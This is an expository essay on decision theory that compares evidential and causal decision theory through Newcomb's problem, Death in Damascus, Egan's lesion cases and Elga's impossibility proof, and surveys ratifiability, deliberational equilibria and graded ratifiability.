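# Conditions on a decision theory and the proofs that they cannot all be met

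## Newcomb's problem and the conditions asked of a decision theory

A decision theory is a general account of which option a rational agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. On the standard account, the agent works out each option's payoff in each way the world might be, weights those payoffs by probability, and takes the option with the highest total, its expected payoff. Economists, statisticians and philosophers all use some version of this rule, and for most decisions, such as whether to insure a house, every version gives the same answer. The versions can give different answers when choosing an option is a sign of something that the choice does not cause.

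Philosophers judge the rival versions partly by their verdicts on single cases and partly by general conditions that any sensible theory should meet. For example, a rational agent should not take an option that is worse than another whatever happens, and should not accept a series of offers that leads to a sure loss. Each condition seems nearly undeniable by itself, but decision theorists have found cases in which the conditions conflict, and in some instances have proved that they do. Newcomb's problem is the oldest of the cases discussed here, and most of the later ones also use its central device, a predictor.

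### Two ways to value an option

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a version with small stakes. A game-show contestant faces two closed boxes, L (for "less") and M (for "more"), and may take only one. Earlier, a predictor guessed which box the contestant would take. If the guess was L, the producers put $100 in L and $110 in M. If the guess was M, they left L empty and put $10 in M. Whichever box the contestant takes, there is a 90% chance that the predictor guessed correctly. The contestant's choice cannot change what the boxes hold.

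| | Predictor foresaw L | Predictor foresaw M |
|---|---|---|
| Take L | $100 | $0 |
| Take M | $110 | $10 |

In the famous version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The structure is the same, with "both boxes" in place of M.

The columns of the table are *states*: ways the world may be that the choice does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, weights the states by their probability given that the agent chooses the option in question. The result is the option's news value, V, so called because it measures how glad the agent would be to learn of having chosen it. Writing K for a state,

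V(X) = Σ P(K | X) × (payoff of X in K)

and here

V(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

V(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

An agent who follows EDT takes L. Causal decision theory (CDT) has several formulations, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis among others, which agree in ordinary cases. Its followers weight the states by their present probability, whatever the option would indicate about them:

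U(X) = Σ P(K) × (payoff of X in K)

Let p be the contestant's present probability that the predictor foresaw L. Then U(L) = 100p, and U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. Whatever the value of p, U(M) is $10 higher because M pays $10 more in each state, so an agent who follows CDT takes M.

Both rules have kept this form, though the notation has changed. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) writes them in the notation of causal inference. An EDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who in fact do a. A CDT agent picks the act that maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a. Suppose that a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smokers will still fare worse on average than non-smokers, but only E(U | A = a) reflects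 that gap. Sjölander is also explicit, where many authors are vague, that the agent computes either quantity within its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. He thinks this is partly because people imagine a nearly infallible predictor and let its strangeness drive their intuitions, though the conflict does not require one. With the payoffs above, a predictor of reliability r gives V(L) = 100r and V(M) = 110 − 100r, so EDT favours L when r exceeds 55%. With the famous stakes, the threshold is 50.05%. Neal argues that a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could exceed such a threshold with present technology, and that in so mundane a case the right choice is plainly to take both boxes. However, the argument for taking one box still applies there, because people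 who take one box still tend to find it full. The cases about regret and wealth address why that should or should not count.

### The view from each choice

Learning one's own choice is evidence too. Someone who has learned only that they took L should be 90% sure that the predictor foresaw L, and can ask from there how good each box looks. Call this the L-perspective, and write U_X(Y) for the causal utility of Y as judged by someone who has just learned only that they chose X:

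U_X(Y) = Σ P(K | X) × (payoff of Y in K)

From the L-perspective, M is worth 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 10 = 100. From the M-perspective, L is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. The other two entries are the news values already computed, since U_X(X) always equals V(X).

| | Worth of L | Worth of M |
|---|---|---|
| Having learned only that they chose L | 90 | 100 |
| Having learned only that they chose M | 10 | 20 |

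EDT compares the two cells on the diagonal, 90 and 20, each judged from a different perspective. CDT compares cells along a row, within a single perspective, and M has the higher value in both rows. Before the choice, the contestant's perspective lies between the two rows. If l is the contestant's own probability of taking L, then p = 0.1 + 0.8l, which gives U(L) = 10 + 80l and U(M) = 20 + 80l. As l falls, the contestant expects less money from either option, but M stays $10 ahead. CDT's verdict here is therefore stable, meaning that it does not change with the agent's option probabilities. Many of the later cases lack this stability.

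### When dominance reasoning is safe

The causal argument for M is a dominance argument, because M is better than L in every state and so there is no need to know which state obtains. Arguments of this form can go badly wrong. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. If passing is worth 100, studying takes away 10, and the chance of passing is 80% with study and 30% without, then not studying is better by 10 whether he passes or fails. Yet the expected value of studying is 70, and that of not studying is 30. The student's argument fails because whether he passes depends on whether he studies, so "pass" and "fail" are not states.

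The same care is needed if Newcomb's problem is redrawn with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", because CDT needs columns that the choice does not influence. In the new table, L pays 100 or 0, M pays 10 or 110, and neither dominates. The contestant is 90% sure that the predictor is right whichever box they take, so the columns look independent of the choice, and the weighted sums are again 90 for L and 20 for M, this time without any appeal to news. A causal theorist will answer that the independence is only statistical. Once the predictor has guessed L, taking L *makes* the guess right and taking M makes it wrong. The choice influences whether the guess is right but not what the guess was, so CDT can use columns for what the predictor guessed but not these.

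How the prediction is made can also matter. Neal argues that only a predictor who simulated the contestant's thoughts could come close to perfect accuracy. Functionalism holds that consciousness depends on how a mind's processes are organised, whatever they run on. On that view, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was not the original. The contestant might therefore be the simulation, whose choice does determine what goes into the box. The box's contents then no longer count as a state, and Neal concludes that CDT also recommends taking only one box.

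Deterministic laws raise a harder question about which columns to use. If such laws hold, then together with a full description of the world in the distant past they entail everything that anyone does now. Nobody has causal control over the laws or the past, so a causal theorist would like to hold both fixed while comparing options. But holding both fixed leaves only one option possible, as *Decision-making under determinism* explains. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, built betting problems on this difficulty, and Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, restates them as a pair. In both, the agent is more than 50% confident in a particular set of deterministic laws, D. In the first problem, the agent raises a hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and cares only about being right. In the second, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the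 first moment of 1900, given D, entails that the agent raises the hand now. The agent gains a million if H is true, and a further thousand for keeping the hand down. Holding the laws fixed gives the natural answer to the first problem, which is to raise the hand. Holding the past fixed turns the second into Newcomb's problem, with keeping the hand down as the dominant option. No single set of states gives both answers, and philosophers disagree about whether to give up holding the past fixed, holding the laws fixed, or using the same set of states for both problems. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends the causal side by replying that the two problems need not start from the same probabilities once the agent has deliberated.

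### The conditions

*Dominance* requires that an agent never choose Y when some other option has a better outcome in every state. The rationale is that if an agent would make the same choice whichever state they learned was actual, they do not need to learn which one is. Elga's more careful version applies only when the agent is certain of having no influence over the state and, within each state, strictly prefers every possible outcome of one option to every possible outcome of the other. Even so, some defenders of CDT reject the principle. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, present counterexamples to it and argue for taking both boxes by appealing instead to guidance and to maximising actual value.

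An option X is *ratifiable* if no alternative has a higher causal utility from the perspective of X, that is, if U_X(X) is at least U_X(Y) for every Y. The idea is that someone who has chosen X, and who treats that choice as evidence, should still endorse it. M is ratifiable because U_M(M) is 20 and U_M(L) is 10, but L is not, because U_L(L) is 90 and U_L(M) is 100. In some other problems, including the next case, Death in Damascus, no option is ratifiable.

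Under a *no-regret* condition, an agent should not take an option while knowing that a better-informed future self will wish they had chosen differently. Gallow calls this deontic reflection. L violates it, because a contestant who took L would wish they had taken M on learning the prediction, whichever prediction it was. Ratifiability differs from no regret in that the agent learns only their choice, not the state.

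The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that an option that is impermissible on a menu stay impermissible when somebody adds an irrelevant option. In the usual example, attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner prefers steak to chicken until the waiter mentions that there is also fish, and then orders the chicken. Other authors use the same name for other principles, such as the claim that a preference between X and Y should depend only on the four numbers in a table of perspectives like the one above. It also takes some work to say when a small decision is part of a larger one, especially if a predictor reacts to the whole menu, and Gallow's defence of CDT depends on this last point.

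*Dynamic consistency* requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand, provided that its values have not changed. A plan is of little use if the agent will predictably abandon it. Statisticians face the same requirement when they choose a rule before seeing the data and must then follow it. A rule that looks best in advance because it guards against the worst case may give advice that is no longer credible once the data are in. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proposes criteria that avoid this conflict. The decision-maker scores a rule in advance by the worst case among the beliefs she expects to hold after seeing each possible result. Gallow uses a related condition for choices made in stages. Suppose a diner is permitted to order steak from a menu of chicken, steak and fish. If the diner is instead offered either the fish or a later choice between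 chicken and steak, the condition permits declining the fish. Gallow restricts the condition to agents who are certain that they will stay rational, keep their desires and learn nothing unexpected.

*Non-exploitability* requires that a theory not leave its followers open to a series of offers that are each acceptable by their own standards but together leave them worse off than another available series of choices. An exploitable agent might pay to see the same options in a different order, or pay to undo a choice just made. The condition is intuitively appealing, but how much it counts against a theory depends on what is to blame for the loss. Gallow argues that an agent who cannot commit to later choices is like a group that overgrazes a common pasture, because each step is rational but the steps together are ruinous. Sjölander makes a related complaint that authors often claim one theory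 outperforms another without defining good performance. His own measure is how a whole population would fare if an intervention made everyone in it follow the same theory.

A decision theory meets the condition of *self-recommendation* if an agent who uses it to decide which theory to follow would choose that same theory. An agent who follows a theory that fails this condition seems to have reason, by that theory's own standards, to abandon it.

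These conditions already conflict in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the contestant can choose a plan before the predictor guesses, and that the guess responds to the plan. The plan is then one cause of what the boxes hold, so under CDT a plan to take L is worth $90 and a plan to take M is worth $20. The CDT agent therefore plans to take L. Once the boxes are full, however, the agent values M at $10 more than L and breaks the plan by taking M. If asked in advance which theory to follow, the agent would pick one that leads to L. So L fails dominance, ratifiability and no regret, while CDT, which selects M, fails dynamic consistency and self-recommendation.

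The causal theorist's standard answer, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. This is coherent, but it implies that the agent would be glad to be a different kind of agent. A commenter under the LessWrong post *can you control the past* applies this reasoning to an agent that can rewrite itself. The successor, nicknamed "Son-of-CDT", takes one box if the prediction was made after the rewriting and both boxes if it was made before, which the commenter does not find sane.

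### What an impossibility proof establishes

In a clash like this one, a defender of CDT or EDT can hope that somebody will invent a better theory. An impossibility proof tries to remove that hope by showing that no theory in some broad class, including theories nobody has thought of yet, satisfies every condition on a list. The model is Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) calls an axiom an "Arrovian impossibility" if no rule obeys it on every input. A single awkward decision problem is therefore enough to show that a theory breaks a condition, even if the theory respects that condition in every decision a real person ever faces.

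Elga's proof about deterministic laws is short enough to give whole. He considers every theory that values an option by its expected payoff under the probabilities the agent would have on the *supposition* of choosing it. EDT belongs to this family, with ordinary conditional probability as the way of supposing, and so do the main causal theories, which suppose differently. Take the two hand-raising problems and write down the supposed probabilities, whatever they are:

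| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing the hand goes up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing the hand stays down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros come from the definition of H. If D is true, then H is true exactly when the hand goes up. Each row adds up to 1.

In the first problem, raising the hand is right only if D is true, so raising it is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f. To endorse D, the agent needs a > d + f, and hence a > d. In the second, let the prize for H be m and the bonus for keeping the hand down be t. Raising the hand is worth m(a + b) and keeping it down is worth md + t. According to the dominance argument, the agent should keep it down for any positive m and t, however small t is relative to m. This requires a + b ≤ d, and hence a ≤ d, which contradicts the first problem's requirement that a > d.

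A companion proof bears on the choice of states. Assume that supposing either option leaves the agent's probabilities for H and D unchanged. Then a + b = d, because H must be equally likely in both rows, and a = e, because D must be as well. Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most one half. But under this assumption a is the agent's probability for D, which was more than one half. An agent who thinks D more likely than not therefore cannot treat both the past and the laws as independent of the choice.

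We therefore have to give up the verdict on the first bet, the verdict on the second, or the assumption that the right theory works by supposition. The proof doesn't settle which. One could drop the first verdict by holding that, if determinism is true, people do have some influence over what the laws are. Evidential theorists readily drop the second. James Joyce argues that Ahmed's original bet on the past is not a genuine Newcomb problem, so dominance reasoning does not apply to it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, trace the problem to the standard way of evaluating claims about what would happen if someone acted otherwise, which assumes that deterministic laws would have to break. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb cases to support CDT and Ahmed's to support EDT, and offers a new account meant to get both right.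 The drawbacks of these responses differ a good deal, and have to be shown by arguments outside the proof.

Fusco holds that Elga's proof is valid but beside the point. Elga assumes that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco objects that the prizes differ, and that for a causal theorist the prizes can rationally change how likely the agent thinks they are to choose each option. This in turn changes the probabilities the agent assigns to the predictor's guesses or to the facts about 1900.

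She illustrates this with two problems about a person in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% sure of staying there tonight and equally sure that a good predictor foresaw it. In the first, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was Hoboken, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it was Secaucus. Staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, and staying looks better still as the person leans towards it. In the second, the predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if the prediction was Hoboken, and $5 waits in Secaucus regardless. Going to Secaucus is now $5 better whatever the prediction was, and the person ends up confident of going. The person starts with the same probabilities in both problems, but ends deliberation with different ones and makes opposite choices. Elga's algebra rules out this pair of verdicts for any single set of final probabilities, but the charge against CDT requires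 ruling it out for a single starting point.

A defender of Elga's proof can insist that the agent face both hand-raising problems at once. Fusco replies that the payoffs then add up to a new problem. If k is the prize for being right about D, keeping the hand down dominates only if t is greater than k, so CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't settle the answer. This reply seems to work against the proof as Elga states it. But it requires the causal theorist to accept that hearing what the prizes are can be a good reason to change one's mind about the state of the world in 1900. A reader who finds that unacceptable will probably look again for the faulty premise.

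## Death in Damascus and the demand for ratifiable choices

In Newcomb's problem, M stays $10 ahead of L no matter how confident the contestant becomes of taking either box. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper published a case in which no option stays ahead. Armendt (2019) quotes their version in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at his door there and explains that he was surprised because he had known he was to find the man in Aleppo.

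Gibbard and Harper then add a predictor. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city where they are. The man knows this, so he would see being in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city, even though nothing he does now can change the entry.

In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski has the traveller start in Aleppo and assigns a value of 1000 to avoiding Death and 0 to meeting him.

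| | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1000 |
| Go | 1000 | 0 |

Suppose that the predictions are so good that we can ignore the chance of error, and let g be the traveller's own probability of going to Damascus. Then g is also the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus, and

U(stay) = 1000g

U(go) = 1000(1 − g)

A traveller who is 30% likely to go values going at 700 and staying at 300, so under CDT they should go. But as they pack and the probability of going rises to 90%, the value of staying rises to 900 and the value of going falls to 100. If they unpack, that probability falls and going becomes worth more again. CDT always favours the city the traveller is less likely to choose.

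| | Worth of staying | Worth of going |
|---|---|---|
| Having learned only that they stay | 0 | 1000 |
| Having learned only that they go | 1000 | 0 |

Neither option is ratifiable, because in each row the alternative is worth more than the option chosen. This pattern holds as long as Death's book is right more often than not. EDT does not have this problem, since V is 0 for both cities and they tie. Podgorski finds this result dispiriting but intuitively correct.

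### Jeffrey's test and Skyrms's criticism

Ratifiability began as a repair to EDT. Jeffrey had built his system to handle cases where the states depend on what the agent does, and he wanted to avoid any notion of causation. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the option with the highest news value is not always the one to choose. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey therefore required that an acceptable option be best by the probabilities the agent expects to have after finally deciding on it. L fails this test and M passes, so an evidentialist who applies it can take M, apparently without mentioning causes.

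Skyrms argued that the test still relies on causal judgements. Jeffrey had stated it only informally, and Skyrms found just one precise version that makes sense, the one used here, which compares the options by their causal utility U. V cannot be used instead, because once the agent is certain of doing X, Y has probability zero and the probabilities given Y are undefined. To calculate U, the agent must first identify states that the choice does not influence, which takes a causal judgement. An agent who has made that judgement could simply maximise U. Skyrms concluded that the test mattered less as a way to rescue Jeffrey's system than for the questions it raised about deliberation, self-knowledge and game theory.

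Skyrms considers an agent who will learn something before choosing, if only from her own reflection. She knows that she will then choose the option with the highest U, and she knows what she would choose given each thing she might learn. Skyrms proves that she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable option. An option X is best given each finding that would lead her to choose it, so it is also best given only that one of those findings turned up. That is what she learns when she learns that she chose X, so X is ratifiable. If she faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she is certain from the start that she will take both boxes.

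Death in Damascus has no ratifiable option, so nobody can have this kind of self-knowledge there. Skyrms shows the same for a "mean demon", who arranges a loss of 50 if he foresees option 1 and a loss of 100 if he foresees option 2. If the agent still knows that she will maximise U, but no longer knows how she will break a tie, her only consistent state of mind is to assign a probability of 2/3 to option 1 and 1/3 to option 2, which gives each an expected loss of 33⅓.

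### When no option passes

If ratifiability is a strict requirement, the traveller faces a rational dilemma, in which no choice is rational. Podgorski doubts that a dilemma here is much stranger than both cities being permissible, but a theory that forbids every option does not help the traveller decide where to go. An obvious amendment is to apply the test only when some option passes it and to permit every option otherwise, so that the traveller may go to either city.

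The amendment doesn't help when the only ratifiable option is terrible. Skyrms raised this objection in 1984, and Schwarz illustrates it in *Back to ratificationism?* with two boxes, one black and one white. If a nearly perfect predictor foresaw that you would open the black box, she put $2 in it and $1 million in the white one. If she foresaw the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Whichever box you settle on, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. Suppose there is also a third option, to open neither box and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that, she left both boxes empty, so this is the only ratifiable option.

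Opening neither box is ratifiable, since someone who has settled on it expects the boxes to be empty. It is also the only ratifiable option, so a rule to choose the best of the ratifiable options selects it and yields a cent, though opening either box brings at least a dollar. Podgorski's formulation requires an option both to be ratifiable and to have the highest U. An agent who starts out undecided between the boxes then has no permissible option, because opening neither does not have the highest U and opening either box is not ratifiable. Grading options by how far they fall short of ratifiability avoids this result but has a separate difficulty with added options.

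### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Skyrms also described how the agent deliberates. The traveller compares the cities and becomes a little more confident of choosing the one that looks better. This changes the traveller's probabilities for where Death is, so the traveller compares the cities again. Skyrms requires this process to "seek the good", meaning that an option gains probability exactly when it looks better than the agent's current expectation from the whole problem. If the adjustment is continuous, deliberation settles at an equilibrium, where the agent has no reason to change further. Armendt notes that an agent who adjusts in separate steps may swing back and forth, though the swings die out if the steps shrink in a suitable way.

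In Death in Damascus, the traveller reaches equilibrium at g = ½, where each city is worth 500. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, and James Joyce (2012) build versions of CDT on such equilibria. Arntzenius's guiding principle, named after an Edith Piaf song, rules out foreseeable regret: if someone can predict that she will wish she had decided differently, she is not fully rational. He argues that standard CDT satisfies this principle and EDT does not, but he still regards instability as a problem for CDT and proposes deliberation as the solution.

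The equilibrium shifts when one city is more attractive than the other. Suppose the traveller's friends and family live in Aleppo, so being there is worth 100 more whatever Death does.

| | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 1100 |
| Go | 1000 | 0 |

Let s be the traveller's probability of staying, which is again the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Then

U(stay) = 100s + 1100(1 − s) = 1100 − 1000s

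U(go) = 1000s

These are equal when s = 0.55, and each city is then worth 550. When s is above 0.55, going looks better and s falls, and when s is below 0.55, the reverse happens. So deliberation ends with the traveller 55% confident of staying. More generally, if Aleppo is worth b more than Damascus whatever Death does, the equilibrium is at s = ½ + b/2000. Even with b = 900, the traveller stops at 95% without having decided to stay.

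To many people this looks like the wrong answer. The traveller will almost certainly die either way, and can do so among friends by staying or alone after a hard ride through the desert by going. Podgorski holds that, intuitively, only staying is permissible. EDT gives the same verdict, since V is 100 for staying and 0 for going, but none of the causal theories described so far does. Plain CDT permits staying only if the traveller starts out no more than 55% confident of staying. The strict ratifiability rule permits neither city, and the amended rule permits both. An agent at the equilibrium is indifferent between them.

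### Egan's counterexamples

Reed Richter discussed asymmetric cases in 1984, but Andy Egan's 2007 paper made them a standard objection to CDT. In his Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Shooting and hitting is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Mary is a well-trained shot and is fairly confident that she won't shoot. She knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it.

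Suppose Mary thinks her shot would hit with probability 0.2 given that she shoots and 0.8 given that she does not, and that she is 10% likely to shoot. Her present probability that a shot would hit is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, so U(shoot) = 10 × 0.74 − 10 × 0.26 = 4.8. Not shooting has utility 0, so under CDT she should shoot. But once she is sure she will shoot, U(shoot) drops to 10 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = −6. Egan holds that shooting is plainly irrational, because one should not choose the option that "you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome".

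Armendt replies that Egan has combined advice from one time with beliefs from another. CDT favours shooting given what Mary believes at the start. By the time she confidently expects to miss, her probabilities have changed, and CDT favours holding fire. On this view CDT needs no amendment, provided people apply it to the beliefs they have when they act.

The reply answers the charge that CDT recommends acts that people confidently expect to turn out worse, but it does not yield Egan's own verdict that Mary should simply refrain. As she becomes confident of refraining, she becomes confident that a shot would hit, and shooting looks good again. With the numbers above, she settles at a 50% probability of shooting, where both options are worth 0 and CDT permits either.

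Whether that counts against CDT depends partly on whether the intuition about such cases is new evidence. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that it is not, and that if Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's don't either. An example from Schwarz supports Ahmed. In the problem with the black and white boxes, before the one-cent option is added, an evidentialist opens the black box because $2 is better than $1. As she reaches for it, she is nearly certain that the white box holds a million dollars, that the money will still be there whatever she does, and that an adviser who had looked inside would tell her to take the white box. Schwarz thinks her choice is no more rational than taking L in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who prefers staying in Aleppo because 100 is more than 0 is likewise comparing two values that belong to different perspectives.

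A causal theorist can still resist the parallel. M is worth more than L from both perspectives, but whether Damascus is worth more than Aleppo depends on the perspective. Someone might consistently rank options by the perspectives when both give the same ranking, and use some other comparison when they don't. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds Egan's cases compelling and looks for a theory of roughly this kind that stays as close to CDT as those cases allow.

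### Randomising, and a coin with a price

If Death can predict the traveller's choices but not a coin toss, it is natural to decide by tossing a coin. Harper proposed this in 1986, adding a mixed choice to the options, which is a decision to let a random device pick among them. A traveller who has decided to toss a fair coin has no reason to think Death is more likely to be in one city than the other. Staying, going and tossing are then each worth 500, so tossing is ratifiable.

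However, letting the man use a coin solves the problem only by changing it. Paul Weirich imagines that Death would know if the man used a coin, and would break off his appointments to find him wherever he was. Skyrms adds that the drawbacks of randomising might outweigh its benefits, or that a demon might foresee how the coin will land. He concludes that we can't assume that a ratifiable option exists.

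In 2014, Ahmed used the coin as an objection. In his version, the traveller can pay a small fee for a toss, and Death can predict whether the traveller pays but not how the coin will land. Podgorski sets the fee at 1, and the traveller goes to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails. Each row in this table is a state.

| | Stay | Go | Buy the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book names Aleppo, coin lands heads | 0 | 1000 | −1 |
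| Book names Aleppo, coin lands tails | 0 | 1000 | 999 |
| Book names Damascus, coin lands heads | 1000 | 0 | 999 |
| Book names Damascus, coin lands tails | 1000 | 0 | −1 |

Wherever Death is, the toss yields 999 or −1 with equal probability, so both V and U are 499. EDT gives each city a value of 0, so an evidentialist buys the toss. Under CDT, let q be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 1000(1 − q) and going is worth 1000q. These add up to 1000, so at least one of them is 500 or more, and the toss never has the highest U. An agent who follows CDT would refuse the toss at any fee above zero, although, as Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death*, it would cut the chance of dying from nearly 1 to ½.

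Deliberation doesn't change this, since the traveller ends up at even odds between the cities and gives the toss no probability. For this reason, Levinstein and Soares use Ahmed's case against Joyce's version of CDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon thinks that risk aversion may make another of Egan's cases less of a problem for CDT. In that case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he believes that only a psychopath would press it. Solomon accepts that risk aversion does not explain Ahmed's case. At the equilibrium, each city already looks like an even gamble between 1000 and 0, so a risk-averse person has no reason to buy the toss, which is an even gamble between 999 and −1.

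A causal theorist can point out that every traveller who dies would have lived by going to the other city, and that the coin does nothing to move Death. This is true, but the theorist says the same to the contestant who takes M, and here it is much harder to accept. At the equilibrium the traveller is 50% confident that Death is in Aleppo and practically certain that Death is wherever the traveller will be. U uses only the first belief, so it puts the chance of surviving a stay in Aleppo at one half, though the traveller would forecast that anyone who stays there will almost certainly die.

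The LessWrong entry *Death in Damascus* adds a side bet to the choice of city. The traveller can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 on survival. At even odds the ticket looks worth $5.50, so according to the entry the traveller settles on buying it and being undecided between the cities. If Death's predictions are always right, the ticket never pays out.

### Whether a probability answers the question

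Arntzenius and Joyce offer a claim about what the agent should believe at the end of deliberation, but the agent was asking what to do. Someone who asks which city to be in and hears "55% Aleppo" may reasonably object, as Podgorski does, that this isn't an answer. The equilibrium isn't advice to choose at random either, which some agents can't do and others may be penalised for.

Joyce's reply draws on David Velleman's view that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. On that view, dividing probability between two cities is itself a kind of decision. This is a substantial claim about the mind to accept for the sake of a decision theory. Armendt's account assumes less. At the equilibrium the options tie, and the agent picks one arbitrarily. In the asymmetric case, though, this means that picking Damascus is no mistake, which Egan's sympathisers deny. Plommer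 (2015) objects that the version Arntzenius and David Wallace defend, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, miscalculates expected utility in many of these cases. He tentatively defends Joyce's route to a similar process.

Schwarz accepts the complaint about missing advice but thinks it has no force. In the problem with the two boxes, anyone who decides on either box knows that the other holds far more, so it is rational to remain undecided. He then considers the idea that deliberation directly produces a state of mind, since someone who decides on Aleppo may never get there. If the options are really states of decision, then states of indecision are options too, and being undecided in the right proportions is both ratifiable and better than the cent. Schwarz is attracted to this view but not fully convinced, because someone could attach a penalty to indecision just as Ahmed attaches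 a fee to the coin.

### Probabilities for one's own choices

All of these calculations assume that the traveller has option probabilities. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and others have denied that an agent can have them while deliberating, a thesis known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument is that if betting odds are what reveal a probability, a bet on one's own choice can't reveal it, because the bet gives its holder a reason to choose so as to win. Levi argues that people cannot predict their own choice and also see themselves as free to make it. According to Huw Price, a deliberating agent cannot have enough evidence for such a prediction.

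If the thesis is right, CDT lacks the option probabilities it needs in Death in Damascus and so gives no verdict. The thesis may also threaten EDT, if a probability given an option makes sense only when the option itself has a probability. Podgorski notes that an evidentialist can more easily relax this requirement, because the option probabilities don't affect the evidentialist's choice. The test for ratifiability is in the same position as EDT, since it too uses only the probabilities given each option.

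Alan Hájek has argued against the thesis, and the arguments for it seem too weak to support it. The trouble with bets shows that betting is a poor way to measure these probabilities, not that they don't exist. People also often have good evidence about what they will choose. Someone who has turned down every job offer abroad for twenty years can seriously consider a new one while thinking they will probably turn it down too.

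Joyce grants that agents can assign probabilities to their own options but denies that the initial ones should settle the choice. Suppose the traveller knows they are lazy and will probably stay in Aleppo. Under plain CDT, this is a reason to go to Damascus, since Death will have foreseen the laziness. Joyce finds that absurd, because the traveller can overturn the evidence by choosing. In Death in Damascus, deliberation seems to keep the initial probabilities from settling the choice, since every starting point leads to even odds.

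An agent's initial probabilities can still affect how well she does, although they were not supposed to matter. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards the agent for doing what he predicted. The reward is 1 for option 1 and 2 for option 2, and both options are ratifiable. An agent who starts out 90% confident that she will choose option 1 values it at 0.9 and option 2 at 0.2, so her confidence in option 1 grows until she is certain of it. An agent who starts out less than two-thirds confident that she will choose option 1 ends up with option 2 and twice the payoff.

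## A hopeless third option and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

CDT's verdict in Death in Damascus depends on how likely the traveller already thinks each choice is. When there are only two options, an attractive rule avoids any reliance on those probabilities. The agent imagines having chosen each option in turn, works out from that perspective how much better or worse it is than the alternative, and takes the option that does better by this measure. So the agent prefers X to Y when

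U_X(X) − U_X(Y) > U_Y(Y) − U_Y(X)

The philosopher David Barnett calls the quantity on each side an option's degree of ratifiability, and the approach "graded ratifiability". With two options, an option is ratifiable if its degree is zero or higher. If neither option is ratifiable, the rule selects the one with the higher degree, which the agent would regret less.

In Newcomb's problem, whichever option someone takes, they expect M to be $10 better than L, so the rule selects M. In the Damascus case where Aleppo is worth 100 more, someone who stays in Aleppo expects to do 900 worse than if they had gone to Damascus, and someone who goes to Damascus expects to do 1100 worse than if they had stayed. The rule selects staying, as Egan's sympathisers want. Without the extra 100, both shortfalls are 1000 and the cities tie.

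Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, reached the same rule in August before learning that Barnett had proposed it. He imagines a nearly perfect predictor who has put $100 in whichever of two boxes, A and B, she expects him to choose. He has evidence that he is 75% likely to choose A. Under CDT, A is worth about $75 and B about $25, so he should choose A even if doing so costs a $10 fee. Pruss thinks it pointless to pay, since he will almost certainly find the $100 either way. Both boxes pass a plain ratifiability test, so that test can't help him choose. But B has a higher degree of ratifiability, scoring 110 (counting the saved fee) to A's 90.

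In another of Pruss's puzzles, neither box is ratifiable. Box A holds $60 if the predictor foresaw B and $10 otherwise, and box B holds $50 if she foresaw A and nothing otherwise. Pruss argues that A is the right choice. The boxes would be on a par if A held $50 and $0 instead, and A actually holds $10 more than that whatever the predictor foresaw. A also has the higher degree, −40 compared with −60 for B.

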